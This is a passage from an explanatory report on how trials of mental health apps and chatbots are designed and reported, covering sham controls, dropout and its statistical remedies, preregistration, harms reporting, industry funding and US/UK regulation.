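A trial can also use a sham without hiding the assignment from participants. In nine of the 30 depression trials that Hosono and colleagues pooled, only the investigators or assessors were blind. Participants who know they have the sham may expect less benefit than those using the real app, even though both groups are kept equally busy.

The direct way to check blinding is to ask participants which group they think they are in. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* (2025) describes a similar check of a sham app before its use in a trial. All but one of the participants believed that the sham was a real treatment. Their depression and quality of life did not change significantly, so the sham was convincing without having an obvious effect of its own. However, the study tested only the sham, and people who have no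 other app to compare it with and no reason to suspect a placebo may be easier to convince than trial participants.

It also matters when researchers ask participants which app they think they had. After eight weeks, someone who feels better may conclude that they had the real app. Correct guesses at that point could mean the blinding failed, or that the app worked. Asking after a few days, before anyone has had much time to improve, avoids most of this problem.

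Researchers need to measure more than once how much participants expect an app to help. Expectations measured before random assignment should be similar in both groups, but they can diverge once people have seen what they were given. If the app group then expects an improvement of seven out of ten and the sham group expects four, a better result in the app group may be due to that difference in expectation.

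Scholten and colleagues took unusual care to control for expectations in a 2016 trial with 138 anxious adolescents. One group played Dojo, a video game that taught ways of managing emotions and then challenged players to use them. The other played Rayman 2, an ordinary adventure game. After assignment, the researchers tried to give both groups the same expectations, then measured those expectations and adjusted the analysis for any remaining difference. Anxiety fell by a similar amount in both groups. Scholten and colleagues thought that Rayman 2 might have trained some of the same skills, since it also rewards perseverance. Controlling for expectations therefore did not settle whether Dojo was ineffective or Rayman 2 also reduced anxiety.

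People who expect more from treatment tend to improve more, but the link is modest. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes in the context of digital mental health interventions* (Schaeuffele, Haering and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 81 groups of psychotherapy patients that found a correlation of 0.18, which means expectation accounted for about 3% of the variation in outcomes. The link appears to be about as strong in digital treatments as in face-to-face therapy. The correlation alone does not show that high expectations cause improvement, because people who are already recovering may be more optimistic.

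A better test would give everyone the same app and randomly vary what they are told about it. *Optimizing Expectations via Mobile Apps* (Gruszka, Burger and Jensen, 2019) proposed using apps for such experiments. An app can deliver the same message to each person, without a clinician whose tone of voice might reveal the assignment.

### Should the placebo effect be subtracted?

Researchers who test an app's content have good reason to treat expectation as a bias and subtract its effect. If people improve as much with a timer as with a course of coping strategies, the strategies are not what helped them, and a health service should not pay extra for them. A company could also raise its users' expectations through advertising without improving its product.

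The opposite view is that the effect of expectation is part of an app's benefit. A person who worries less because an app made them hopeful is still worrying less. The National Elf Service remarked that a digital placebo "need not be a bad thing". Schaeuffele and colleagues want developers to encourage realistic hope, for instance with videos of patients who improved gradually and had setbacks. They warn that unrealistic expectations can undermine a treatment. Most of their specific suggestions are untested.

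Part of this disagreement depends on whether expecting an app to help makes people feel better, which is a benefit, or only makes them say they do. Most app researchers run trials in which participants rate their own mood, and these ratings can't distinguish the two effects. The case for counting expectation as a benefit is therefore weakest in such trials.

The right comparison group also depends on the decision. A health service choosing between an app and nothing should care about the app's whole effect, including any real improvement that comes from hope, but not the inflation from using a waitlist as the comparison. An untreated or usual-care group suits that decision better than a sham. A service choosing between an expensive app and a simple one needs to know what the expensive app's content adds, which requires a sham or a direct comparison between the two.

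## What do dropout and disuse do to a trial's result?

Some participants in app trials stop answering the questionnaires (study dropout), and some stop using the app (disuse). *The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) separates the two and argues that researchers should report both, because many people do one or the other in any trial of an online health program.

An early trial of MoodGYM, a self-help website for depression, shows how dropout differs from disuse. After six weeks, the researchers could follow up 74.7% of the 182 people in the MoodGYM group, but only 22.5% had completed all five modules. So at least half of the group stayed in the study without finishing the program.

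Disuse lowers the measured effect, because the group's average includes people who barely tried the app. A health service deciding whether to offer the app needs that lower figure, since its patients will also lose interest. Dropout is a more serious problem because it leaves gaps in the data that can make a useless app look effective. Readers have to check how a paper uses the word "dropout", because it can refer to either problem. *Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), for example, uses "dropout" for people who did not finish the program and "attrition" for those who stopped answering.

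### How many people leave?

In the 169 trials that Kraiss and colleagues reviewed, dropout averaged 28.0% in the app groups and 23.7% in the comparison groups by the end of the program, typically after six weeks. Those rates are high compared with trials in leading medical journals, which typically lacked final results for 9% of participants, according to *Handling missing data in RCTs; a review of the top medical journals* (Bell, Fiero and colleagues, 2014). But heavy losses also occur in trials of psychiatric drugs, which commonly lose a third of their patients, as Christensen and Mackinnon (2006) noted in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*.

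Dropout varies widely around the average. *Mindfulness-Based Mobile Apps and Their Impact on Well-Being in Nonclinical Populations* (Schwartz, Ganster and Tran, 2023) reviewed 28 trials in healthy users and found dropout from 0% to 84.7%, with a median of 23.4%. The trial with no dropout had 12 participants, while the one with the highest dropout started with 2,282. In 22 of the 28 trials, the researchers did not state a dropout rate, although the reviewers could usually calculate it from the numbers of participants.

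App groups tend to lose more people than comparison groups, especially when the comparison is a waitlist. In *Data Missing Not at Random in Mobile Health Research*, Goldberg, Bolt and Davidson (2021) examined 36 trials that compared an app with a waitlist or no treatment. Dropout averaged 23.3% in the app groups and 15.4% in the comparison groups, and when they pooled the trials, the odds of dropping out were about twice as high with an app. They cite an earlier analysis in which this gap almost disappeared when the comparison group was also given something to do.

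Dropout is similar in trials of purpose-built chatbots. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covered 41 trials and found average dropout of 21.8% in the chatbot groups, with odds of leaving about 1.3 times those in the comparison groups. In trials of up to eight weeks, the odds were 1.5 times as high against a waitlist but about equal against an active comparison. Using an app or chatbot takes effort, whereas people on a waitlist have little to do and a reward to wait for. A sham app therefore makes dropout more even between the groups, as well as controlling for expectation.

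Outside trials, most people abandon mental health apps quickly. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) used data from a commercial panel on 93 popular Android apps between August 2017 and July 2018. The study took the people who installed and opened each app on a given day and calculated the share who opened it on each of the next 30 days. The median share across the apps was 3.9% on day 15 and 3.3% on day 30, and papers often cite these figures.

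Someone who meditates only on Sundays would count as absent on most of those days, so more than 3.3% of people may still have been using a typical app after a month. The median at day 30 was 8.9% for the two peer-support apps but 0% for breathing-exercise apps. *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior* cites a review of 11 programs in which only 7% to 42% of people who signed up were still moderate users after four to six weeks.

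### How dropout can create a false benefit

Suppose a trial gives an app to 100 people and puts another 100 in a comparison group. The app has no effect, and both groups improve by 2 points on average. In the app group, 30 people who have not improved lose patience and never return the final questionnaire. Those 30 added nothing to the group's total improvement, so the 70 who stayed must have improved by an average of 2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 2.86 points.

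In the comparison group, 30 people also leave, but for reasons unrelated to their mood, such as a change of email address. The 70 who remain still improve by 2 points on average. A researcher who compares only the people who stayed will find a benefit of 0.86 points that does not exist. If the standard deviation is 5 points, this is 0.17 standard deviations, or about 60% of the average effect of apps on depression.

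Dropout was 30% in both groups, but equal dropout does not rule out bias, because bias depends on who leaves and why. For the same reason, unequal dropout is a warning sign but does not prove a result wrong.

Dropout can also bias the result against the app. Christensen and Mackinnon suggested that some people leave because they already have what they came for. They gave the example of young people who learn from a short visit to a website that their "lousy feelings" are depression. If the 30 people who left the app group had improved by 4 points each, the 70 who stayed would show an average improvement of only 1.14 points, and the useless app would look harmful.

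Researchers usually compare the starting scores of people who left a trial with those of people who stayed. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports that more people had dropped out of the chatbot group by the one-month follow-up. People who had left by then started with an average PHQ-9 score of 9.6, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed. *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention* also reports more depression, anxiety and stress among people who left a workplace trial. But Jabir and colleagues found no personal characteristic that reliably predicted dropout across chatbot trials.

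Starting scores also cannot show how people who dropped out fared afterwards. People who start with worse scores might improve less because they are harder to help, or more because of regression to the mean. Goldberg and colleagues think it more plausible that people leave app groups because they are not benefiting. This seems a sensible default, but nobody can confirm it from the data a trial has collected.

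### What the remedies assume

About two-thirds of the trials in Kraiss and colleagues' review reported an intention-to-treat analysis, but this method does not determine what score to give someone who never returned the questionnaire.

Eysenbach's version treated all dropouts as having had a neutral or negative outcome. In the example, assuming that nobody who left had changed would give the right average for the app group, 2 points, but would lower the comparison group's average to 1.4 points, because the people who left that group had improved. The false benefit would shrink only from 0.86 to 0.6 points, so an assumption that sounds cautious can still favour the app.

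**Multiple imputation** replaces each missing score with a prediction based on details such as the person's group, age and starting score, with random variation added to reflect the uncertainty. Researchers repeat this many times, analyse each completed dataset and combine the results.

The method assumes that the data are **missing at random**, which means that among people who look alike on everything recorded, those who left did about as well as those who stayed. Despite the name, this allows some kinds of people to leave more often than others. The assumption is false in the example. Unless something in the records distinguishes the 30 disappointed app users, the computer will predict that they improved by about 2.86 points, like everyone else in their group, and the false benefit will remain. Mixed models, another common way to analyse repeated questionnaires, use the same assumption.

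Half of the 36 trials that Goldberg and colleagues examined used multiple imputation or a related method. None tested how the result would change if people had left because of how they were doing, which statisticians call **missing not at random**. A **sensitivity analysis** tests this by making the missing scores progressively worse and checking when the result disappears.

Goldberg and colleagues demonstrated the method on their own trial, which assigned 343 people to a meditation app or a waitlist. Final scores were missing for 60.1% of the app group and 41.7% of the waitlist group. With ordinary multiple imputation, the app reduced distress by 0.34 SD. They then made every imputed score worse by a fixed penalty, measured in SDs of the variation left after accounting for starting scores and group. The benefit fell to 0.28 with a penalty of 0.5, to 0.24 with a penalty of 0.8, and to 0.20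 with a penalty of 1.1, where it was no longer statistically significant.

This result may be less robust than it looks, because the researchers applied the penalty to both groups and the benefit shrank only because the app group had more missing scores. If people left because the app disappointed them, a fairer test would penalise only the app group's missing scores. With the researchers' figures, a penalty of 0.8 would then cut the benefit from 0.34 to about 0.03. To judge how strict a sensitivity analysis is, readers need to know which missing scores the researchers changed and by how much.

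**Lee bounds** avoid guessing the missing scores. The economist David Lee developed them to study whether Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people, raised wages (Lee 2008, *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*). Only people with jobs have wages, and the program also affected who had a job. An app trial has the same problem if the app affects who answers the final questionnaire.

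The method removes people from the group with the higher response rate until the two rates match. Suppose each group starts with ten people, and three leave the app group while nobody leaves the comparison group. The researcher then removes three people from the comparison group. Nobody knows which three to remove, so the researcher calculates the result twice, once without the three highest scores and once without the three lowest.

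| People counted | Improvement in points | Average | App's apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| App group, the 7 who stayed | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2.86 | – |
| Comparison group, all 10 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| Comparison group without its 3 lowest | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2.86 | 0 |
| Comparison group without its 3 highest | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 1.14 | 1.71 |

The bounds run from 0 to 1.71 points and include the true effect of zero, while the simple comparison gave 0.86. If some people had also left the comparison group, the share to remove would be the difference between the two response rates divided by the higher one.

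The width of the bounds depends on how uneven the dropout is. With the average dropout rates from Kraiss and colleagues, the researcher would remove about 6% of the comparison group. If scores follow a bell curve, the bounds would lie about 0.12 SD either side of the simple estimate, so an effect of 0.28 would become a range from 0.16 to 0.40. *Efficacy of micro-video psychological training camp for reducing depression and anxiety* reports a trial in which 36.1% left the intervention group and 8.4% left the comparison group. With dropout that uneven, the bounds would lie about half an SD either side of the estimate, which is too wide to tell whether a typical app helps or harms. These ranges do not include the uncertainty from having a limited sample.

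For example, in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on how people work with AI, the treatment appeared to raise scores on one task by 0.77 points. But the researchers had to trim 29.3% of the control group, and the bounds on the effect ran from −1.58 to 1.90.

Lee bounds apply only to people who would have answered whichever group they were assigned to, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains, so they leave out those whom the app drove away. They also assume that being given the app affects dropout in only one direction, so if it makes some people leave, it can't persuade anyone to stay who would otherwise have left. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) points out that this may be too strong an assumption to make about every person.

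The example with 100 people per group breaks this rule. Some of the people who left the comparison group at random would have stayed if given the app. Because both groups lost 30%, the method would remove nobody and return the false benefit of 0.86 points with no range around it. Lee bounds are therefore most useful when dropout is clearly higher in one group and a single reason plausibly explains the difference.

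None of these remedies can recover the missing answers. Researchers will usually learn more by spending money on getting people to complete the final questionnaire, including those who stopped using the app months ago, than by spending it on sophisticated analysis.

### Estimating the effect on people who use the product

Someone who plans to use an app every day may care little about its average effect on a group in which many people ignored it. Elkes, Cro and colleagues (2024), in *User engagement in clinical trials of digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 184 reports of trials of self-guided apps and websites. All the main analyses included participants regardless of how much they used the product. Only 19 reports added an estimate that took use into account, and 17 of those did so by excluding people who had used the product too little.

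Excluding people who drop out or use the chatbot too little breaks the random assignment, as in the invented chatbot trial described earlier. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* describes a study that began with 559 people in its chatbot group. Of these, 132 dropped out, and the researchers then excluded another 236 who had completed fewer than 15 days. The result is based on the remaining 191 people, about a third of those who started.

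The other two reports estimated a **complier average causal effect**, which preserves the random assignment. Suppose an app group does 1.4 points better on average than its comparison group, but half the people in the app group never opened the app. If the app could not have affected those people, the whole benefit must have come from the other half, who gained an average of 2.8 points. The assumption fails if being offered an app gives people hope, or if the researchers count people who benefited from light use as non-users.

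Accounting for how much participants used the programs made little difference to the results. In the trials that excluded participants with low use, the benefit rose from 0.14 to 0.18 SD, and in the two that used the better method, it rose from 0.16 to 0.19 SD. Disuse may therefore explain some of the weakness of self-guided programs, but probably not most of it, although few trials have checked.

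### Low dropout in chatbot trials has a price

Trials of general-purpose chatbots can avoid much of the dropout problem by paying participants. Paid panels such as Prolific, which Kirk and colleagues used, can keep most participants for weeks, including people who are bored with the chatbot or feel no better. This removes much of the need for the remedies above and is an improvement on a trial that loses 28% of its app group.

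Efforts to keep people in a trial can make it less like ordinary use. MoodGYM had a completion rate of 22.5% in its trial, but only 0.5% of the 19,607 people who used the open website completed all the modules. Research staff had contacted the trial participants but not the website's visitors. Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues (2021), in *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials*, also warn that people who volunteer for a trial may be more motivated than ordinary users. People paid to discuss their feelings with ChatGPT every evening may have no wish to do so, and someone who opens it at 2 a.m. after an argument may never join a research panel. Even a trial with almost no missing data can therefore end up precisely measuring a kind of chatbot use that is rare outside trials.

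If people drop out, Lee bounds may be harder to justify than in an app trial, because they assume that assignment affects dropout in the same direction for everyone. Some people may leave because they are annoyed at being told to stop using a chatbot they already like, and others because they find it tedious to use one every day. Assignment to the chatbot would then make some people more likely to drop out and others less likely.

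Disuse also needs a new definition. Valentine, Hinton and colleagues, in *A meta-analysis of persuasive design, engagement, and efficacy in 92 RCTs*, found 25 different measures of use across 119 app trials, and about a quarter of the trials reported none. The most common measures were the share of people who completed the program and the average share of modules completed. Neither makes sense for a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which has no program or modules to complete. Counting logins doesn't work either, since a person may stop talking about their loneliness but keep asking for help with spreadsheets. Researchers would need to know what the conversations were about, and finding out is much more intrusive than counting modules.

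### Why heavy use does not mean that a chatbot helps

People who never open a chatbot can hardly benefit from its replies, so records of use are needed to check that a trial tested what it was meant to test. But the evidence from apps gives little support for treating frequent use as a sign of success. *Smartphone apps for depression and anxiety* found no direct link between how many people completed a study and how well the app worked. Apps with more features meant to hold people's interest had larger effects on symptoms but lower completion rates. Valentine and colleagues found that such features were related to neither use nor benefit.

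*Effect of Engagement With Digital Interventions on Mental Health Outcomes* lists some trials in which people who completed more modules improved more, and others in which they did not. Even a clear link between completion and improvement would be hard to interpret, because people who are already recovering may have more energy to complete modules.

Falling use may mean that a chatbot has failed, or that the user learned how to calm down before a difficult meeting and no longer needs to ask. Another user may have stopped because they started talking to their sister instead, which most people would count as a good outcome. In a Mexican trial described later, the benefit outlasted use of the chatbot.

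Heavy use is just as ambiguous. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night may find it comforting, be going through the worst month of their life, or have stopped seeing friends. Distress can both cause heavy use and result from it, so comparing heavy and light users cannot show which came first. In a course of therapy exercises, more use at least means that people received more of the treatment. A general-purpose chatbot has no course to complete, and an increase in emotional conversations could be an early sign of emotional dependence.

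Eysenbach proposed a design that could test whether continued use helps. Researchers first let everyone try the product until only regular users remain, then randomly assign those users to keep or lose access. He noted that this works only if the benefits fade when use stops, so it would miss any lasting benefit.

The design is attractive for chatbots that already have millions of regular users, but its result would need careful interpretation. If people feel worse after losing access, the chatbot may have been helping them, or they may have become dependent on it and be distressed by its absence. Following them long enough to see whether the distress passes would help to distinguish these explanations.

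## Do registration and reporting rules prevent selective results?

Researchers can mislead readers by choosing which results to emphasise after seeing the data, even if every participant completes the trial. The main defence against this **selective reporting** is preregistration. Before enrolling anyone, researchers publish a dated record of what they will measure and when, and name a **primary outcome**, the result they will use to judge whether the product worked. Leading medical journals have required this for two decades, but many researchers register late or change the primary outcome afterwards, and journals often publish their papers anyway.

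### How a useless app can appear to work

Suppose researchers test a useless app and give participants ten questionnaires on different subjects, from anxiety to sleep. Under the usual rule for statistical significance, a *p*-value below 0.05, each questionnaire has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect. If the ten results are independent, the chance that all of them show no effect is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

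Some false positives would make the app look harmful, and a team hoping for good news would not emphasise those. The chance of at least one false positive that favours the app is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. The last column of the table shows the average size of the best result, in SDs, with 100 people in each group.

| Independent outcomes | Chance of any result below *p* = 0.05 | Chance of a significant benefit | Average size of the best result |
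|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 0.26 |

If a trial measures ten independent outcomes, the best result for an app with no effect averages 0.22 SD, not far below the 0.28 SD that real apps achieve for depression. In practice, outcomes are correlated, because people who become less depressed usually become less anxious too. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would fall from 40% to 29%, and the best result would average about 0.15 SD.

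A trial that uses three questionnaires at two time points, and analyses them for everyone, for women and for people with high starting scores, produces 18 results. Researchers can report these selectively without being dishonest. If only anxiety improves, they may come to believe that the app was meant for anxiety.

In one trial, researchers gave 208 students in New Zealand either the meditation app Headspace, another meditation app or a note-taking app for ten days. Headspace users did better than the note-takers on depressive symptoms, adjustment to college and mindfulness, but not on stress, anxiety, resilience or flourishing. The researchers published all seven results, but Headspace would have looked much more impressive if they had published only the first three.

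Researchers who study purpose-built chatbots can choose from many outcomes. Jabir and colleagues counted 203 outcome measures in the 32 studies they reviewed, and about three-quarters of the measures appeared in only one study. For more than half, the researchers cited no evidence that the measure was valid, usually because they had made or adapted it themselves. Readers will rarely notice that an outcome is missing from a report because there is no standard set to compare it with.

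Naming a single primary outcome keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%. Researchers who want to test all ten outcomes can instead require a *p*-value below 0.005 for each, which keeps the overall risk just under 5%, but they then need about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting a real effect on a given outcome.

### How often researchers register late or change the outcome

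In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish only trials registered by the time enrolment began. *Nonpublication Rates and Characteristics of Registered Randomized Clinical Trials in Digital Health* (Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues, 2018) covers 556 trials of websites, text messages, apps and similar programs that finished between April 2010 and April 2013. Researchers had registered only 163 of them (29%) before they started. The share was 51% for trials that began in 2008 or earlier and 22% for later ones. Al-Durra and colleagues suggest that editors increasingly told researchers to register unregistered trials after the fact.

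Late registration does not prevent selective reporting, because the researchers may already know which outcome improved. Taylor and Gorman (2022), in *Registration and primary outcome reporting in behavioral health trials*, argue that it can be worse than no registration, since readers take a registration number as a sign that the researchers followed a plan. Taylor and Gorman examined 136 registered trials of health behaviour programs whose protocols appeared in one journal between 2011 and 2015. Of these trials, 68 were registered in advance. Results had been published for 53 of the 68, and only 16 of those 53 matched their registration.

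Some of the other 37 trials had registry entries too vague to show whether outcomes were switched. An entry that lists wellbeing as an outcome without naming a questionnaire, for example, fits almost any result. But at least 18 of the 53 trials added a primary outcome or promoted a secondary one, and 15 dropped or demoted a registered primary outcome.

Journals with stricter registration rules did little better. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* (2015) covers 181 articles in five leading psychiatry journals, all of which required registration in advance. Twenty-one articles reported unregistered trials, and 61 reported trials that were registered late. Sixty reported trials that were registered in advance with a clear primary outcome, but the outcome later changed in 34 of them. Only 26 of the 181 articles met the journals'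 requirements.

Trials in general medicine have a similar problem. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019), 130 of 389 trials with a clear outcome registered in advance had changed it by publication. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the typical rate was 31%. It also describes an analysis of stroke trials in which disappointing results were associated with omitted outcomes and good results with added ones. Practical reasons alone would not easily explain that pattern.

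For mental health apps, most reviewers have counted registrations without comparing them closely with the papers:

- *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* found registration details in 14 of 27 trials published up to August 2019.
- O'Daffer, Colt and colleagues (2022), in *Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that 5 of 14 Headspace trials were preregistered.
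- Gao and Li rated 29 of 44 trials of digital insomnia programs as having a low risk of selective reporting, largely because the researchers had preregistered them and reported every planned outcome.

In the 176 app trials that Linardon and colleagues scored for quality, the odds of preregistration rose by about 27% with each year of publication. A reader of a recent trial can therefore often compare the paper with its registry entry, which takes a few minutes and is more informative than just checking for a registration number.

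Preregistration cannot stop researchers from changing a plan, sometimes for good reasons, but it lets readers see the change. Taylor and Gorman preregistered a plan to compare papers with published protocols. They found that almost all the protocols postdated the start of the trial, so they used registry entries instead and explained the change in their paper.

### Trials that nobody publishes

By February 2018, 150 of the 556 trials that Al-Durra and colleagues examined (27%) had no published result for any primary outcome, nearly five years or more after the trials ended. The same was true of 14 of the 78 trials (18%) in the group that combined mental health with conditions such as dementia and epilepsy.

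The true share of unpublished trials is probably higher, because nobody can count trials that researchers neither registered nor published. Late registration also makes the share look lower than it is, since researchers often register late because they are about to publish. Among trials registered in advance, 35% remained unpublished, compared with 24% of those registered late. The 35% figure is probably the better estimate, although a few of those trials never started.

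Including unpublished trials can change the overall estimate of a treatment's effect. *Raising Awareness for the Replication Crisis in Clinical Psychology* describes an analysis of trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health, 24% of which were unpublished. Including them cut the average effect from 0.52 to 0.39. This was possible because the funder had a list of the trials it had paid for, but no such list exists for experiments that app companies run on their own users.

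### Few app trials report harms

Researchers can also omit harms. Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials*, found that only 55 of 171 trials of mental health apps reported on adverse events. Where researchers had measured deterioration, 6.7% of app users got worse.

Deterioration was no more common in the app groups than in the comparison groups. Some people get worse during any few weeks, so the 6.7% figure does not mean that apps harmed that share of their users. This is mildly reassuring, but only a minority of trials measured deterioration, and the researchers who ran them may have been more careful about safety in general.

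Even a paper that mentions harms may define them too narrowly. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* describes seven studies that reported no adverse events, although participants' symptoms worsened in one and a sleep treatment led to a sustained increase in mania in another. In a different study, 8.1% of participants felt dependent on the program and 22.6% felt that it did not take them or their problems seriously. Researchers learn about such reactions only if they ask participants about them. In *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, Gómez Bergin and colleagues examined registered trials, found that practice varied widely, and called for dedicated guidelines.

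When people use a chatbot as a confidant, two obvious harms to look for are becoming dependent on it and feeling dismissed by it. A trial that counts only hospital admissions and suicide attempts would miss both.

### When developers test their own product

A developer that tests its own chatbot has a financial stake in the result and controls many of the choices described above. It can compare the chatbot with a waitlist, follow people for two weeks instead of six months, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

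In general medicine, trials with more industry involvement more often report favourable results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, and in 91% of trials with an industry author and 79% of those without. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a study of 190 trials that found more positive results where authors declared a conflict of interest. These comparisons are a reason to want independent replication, but they do not prove bias, because companies may fund the trials they are most confident will succeed.

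Evidence specific to digital products is more limited. Al-Durra and colleagues found that 15 of 38 industry-funded digital health trials (39%) were unpublished, compared with 26% of trials without industry funding. With so few industry-funded trials, that gap could be due to chance.

Academics who invented a therapy can also favour it without a financial stake. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (2015) pooled 240 trials and found larger effects when the investigators believed in the therapy. The odds ratio, which measures how much more often patients did well, was 1.31 times as high in those trials. The difference was not statistically significant for cognitive behavioural therapy, on which many purpose-built chatbots draw.

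Half of the 14 Headspace trials declared a conflict of interest involving the company. In two, Headspace staff helped analyse the data and co-authored the paper. More often the company's role was small, and in ten trials it only gave participants free access to the paid version. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that even this can distort the evidence, because researchers who want to study meditation will pick the app they can get for free. They found only one trial of Headspace's main rival, Calm, so Headspace may look like the better app only because it has been studied more.

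Independent researchers can test ChatGPT or Claude without asking the company for a free licence, but they depend on it for records of how people ordinarily use the product. The company can also change the model during their trial.

### What reporting guidelines require

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what authors should tell readers. The main one for randomised trials is CONSORT, short for Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials. Its 2025 update has 30 items, which include where authors registered the trial, where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan, which outcomes authors changed and why, and how they assessed harms. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also recommends reporting every author's conflicts of interest and any steps taken to limit the influence of those conflicts.

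Three other guidelines cover digital products and AI:

| Guideline | Covers | Asks authors to report, for example |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-EHEALTH (2011) | Trials of web and mobile programs | Whether the evaluators also developed the product, and whether it changed during the trial |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Trials of AI in health care | The version of the AI, how people interacted with it, and any analysis of its errors |
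| CHART (2025) | Studies of the health advice that chatbots give | The model, the date and the exact prompts |

CHART is the only one of these reporting guidelines written for chatbots like ChatGPT, but it mainly suits studies in which researchers ask a chatbot health questions and grade the answers. A trial testing whether a month of conversation makes people less lonely also needs CONSORT and its AI extension.

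Reporting guidelines can make a paper clearer without improving the trial it describes. A team can compare its chatbot with a waitlist, lose half its participants and still satisfy every item on a checklist, as long as it reports both facts. The checklists' developers cannot inspect data or impose penalties, so enforcement falls to editors and unpaid reviewers, and the psychiatry audit shows how often they let problems through. Authors can also ignore the checklists. None of the publications reviewed in *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health* mentioned CONSORT or its e-health extension. The checklists also do not apply to trials that are never written up.

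### Who has to run a trial at all?

In both the US and the UK, a company's duty to produce evidence depends mainly on what it says its product is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Its *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental health devices as products "intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency applies a similar test of medical purpose.

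| What the company says its chatbot does | Usual status in the US | Usual status in the UK | Evidence of benefit needed before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats an anxiety disorder | Medical device | Medical device | Yes, but not always a new randomised trial |
| Helps people relax or manage stress | General wellness product, if low risk | Not a medical device | None under device rules |
| Answers questions and helps with any task | Not a medical device | Not a medical device | None under device rules |

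Even device makers do not always have to run a trial. In the US, a company can often get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In the UK, a company may be able to rely on published studies of an equivalent device, and makers of the lowest-risk devices can certify their own compliance. Advertising law in both countries also requires evidence for health claims, which gives companies another reason to avoid making them.

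General-purpose chatbots fall into the last row. ChatGPT is not a medical device merely because people talk to it about their depression every night, if OpenAI does not offer it as a treatment. The maker of a purpose-built chatbot can move it between the first two rows by rewriting its app store description, without changing the software. The line between wellness and treatment is still unsettled, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory notes in *Paranoid Android*.

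On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how to regulate mental health devices that use generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the outset that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The discussion therefore largely excluded the products that most people use for emotional support. The FDA's *Executive Summary* for the meeting was a discussion paper and proposed no policy changes.

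Six weeks later, the FDA had still not approved any generative AI tool for mental health, according to the law firm Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025). In January 2026 the agency revised its policy on general wellness products, but the changes mainly concerned wearable sensors that estimate measures such as blood pressure.

US law also requires researchers to register many trials of drugs and devices and to post the results, but it usually doesn't cover trials of products that are neither. If a university team tests ChatGPT's effect on loneliness, the pressure to preregister comes mostly from journals, funders and the team's own standards. OpenAI could randomly assign millions of users to a warmer or a cooler version of the chatbot and measure how they felt a month later, and no device regulator would require it to publish the results.

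## How do chatbots built for mental health fare in trials?

Purpose-built chatbots have usually done better than a waitlist. In the largest trial the benefit was about 0.3 SD, close to the average for mental health apps, while some smaller trials reported two or three times as much. Few researchers have used a more demanding comparison than a waitlist, and their results conflict. These differences are easier to understand if you know what the comparison group received, how many people dropped out, how large the effect was, when the researchers registered their plan and who ran the trial.

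### The first Woebot trial and the pooled estimates

Woebot became known through a two-week trial that Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*. They randomised 70 US students who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety, giving 34 of them Woebot and sending the other 36 a link to a government e-book about depression at college. Woebot taught its techniques through short videos and word games, in conversations that its developers had planned as a decision tree.

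At the end of the trial, the Woebot group scored 2.5 points lower than the e-book group on the PHQ-9, an effect of 0.44 SD. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. The e-book controlled for being given something to read, but students had little reason to expect it to help as much as a chatbot that messaged them every day or two.

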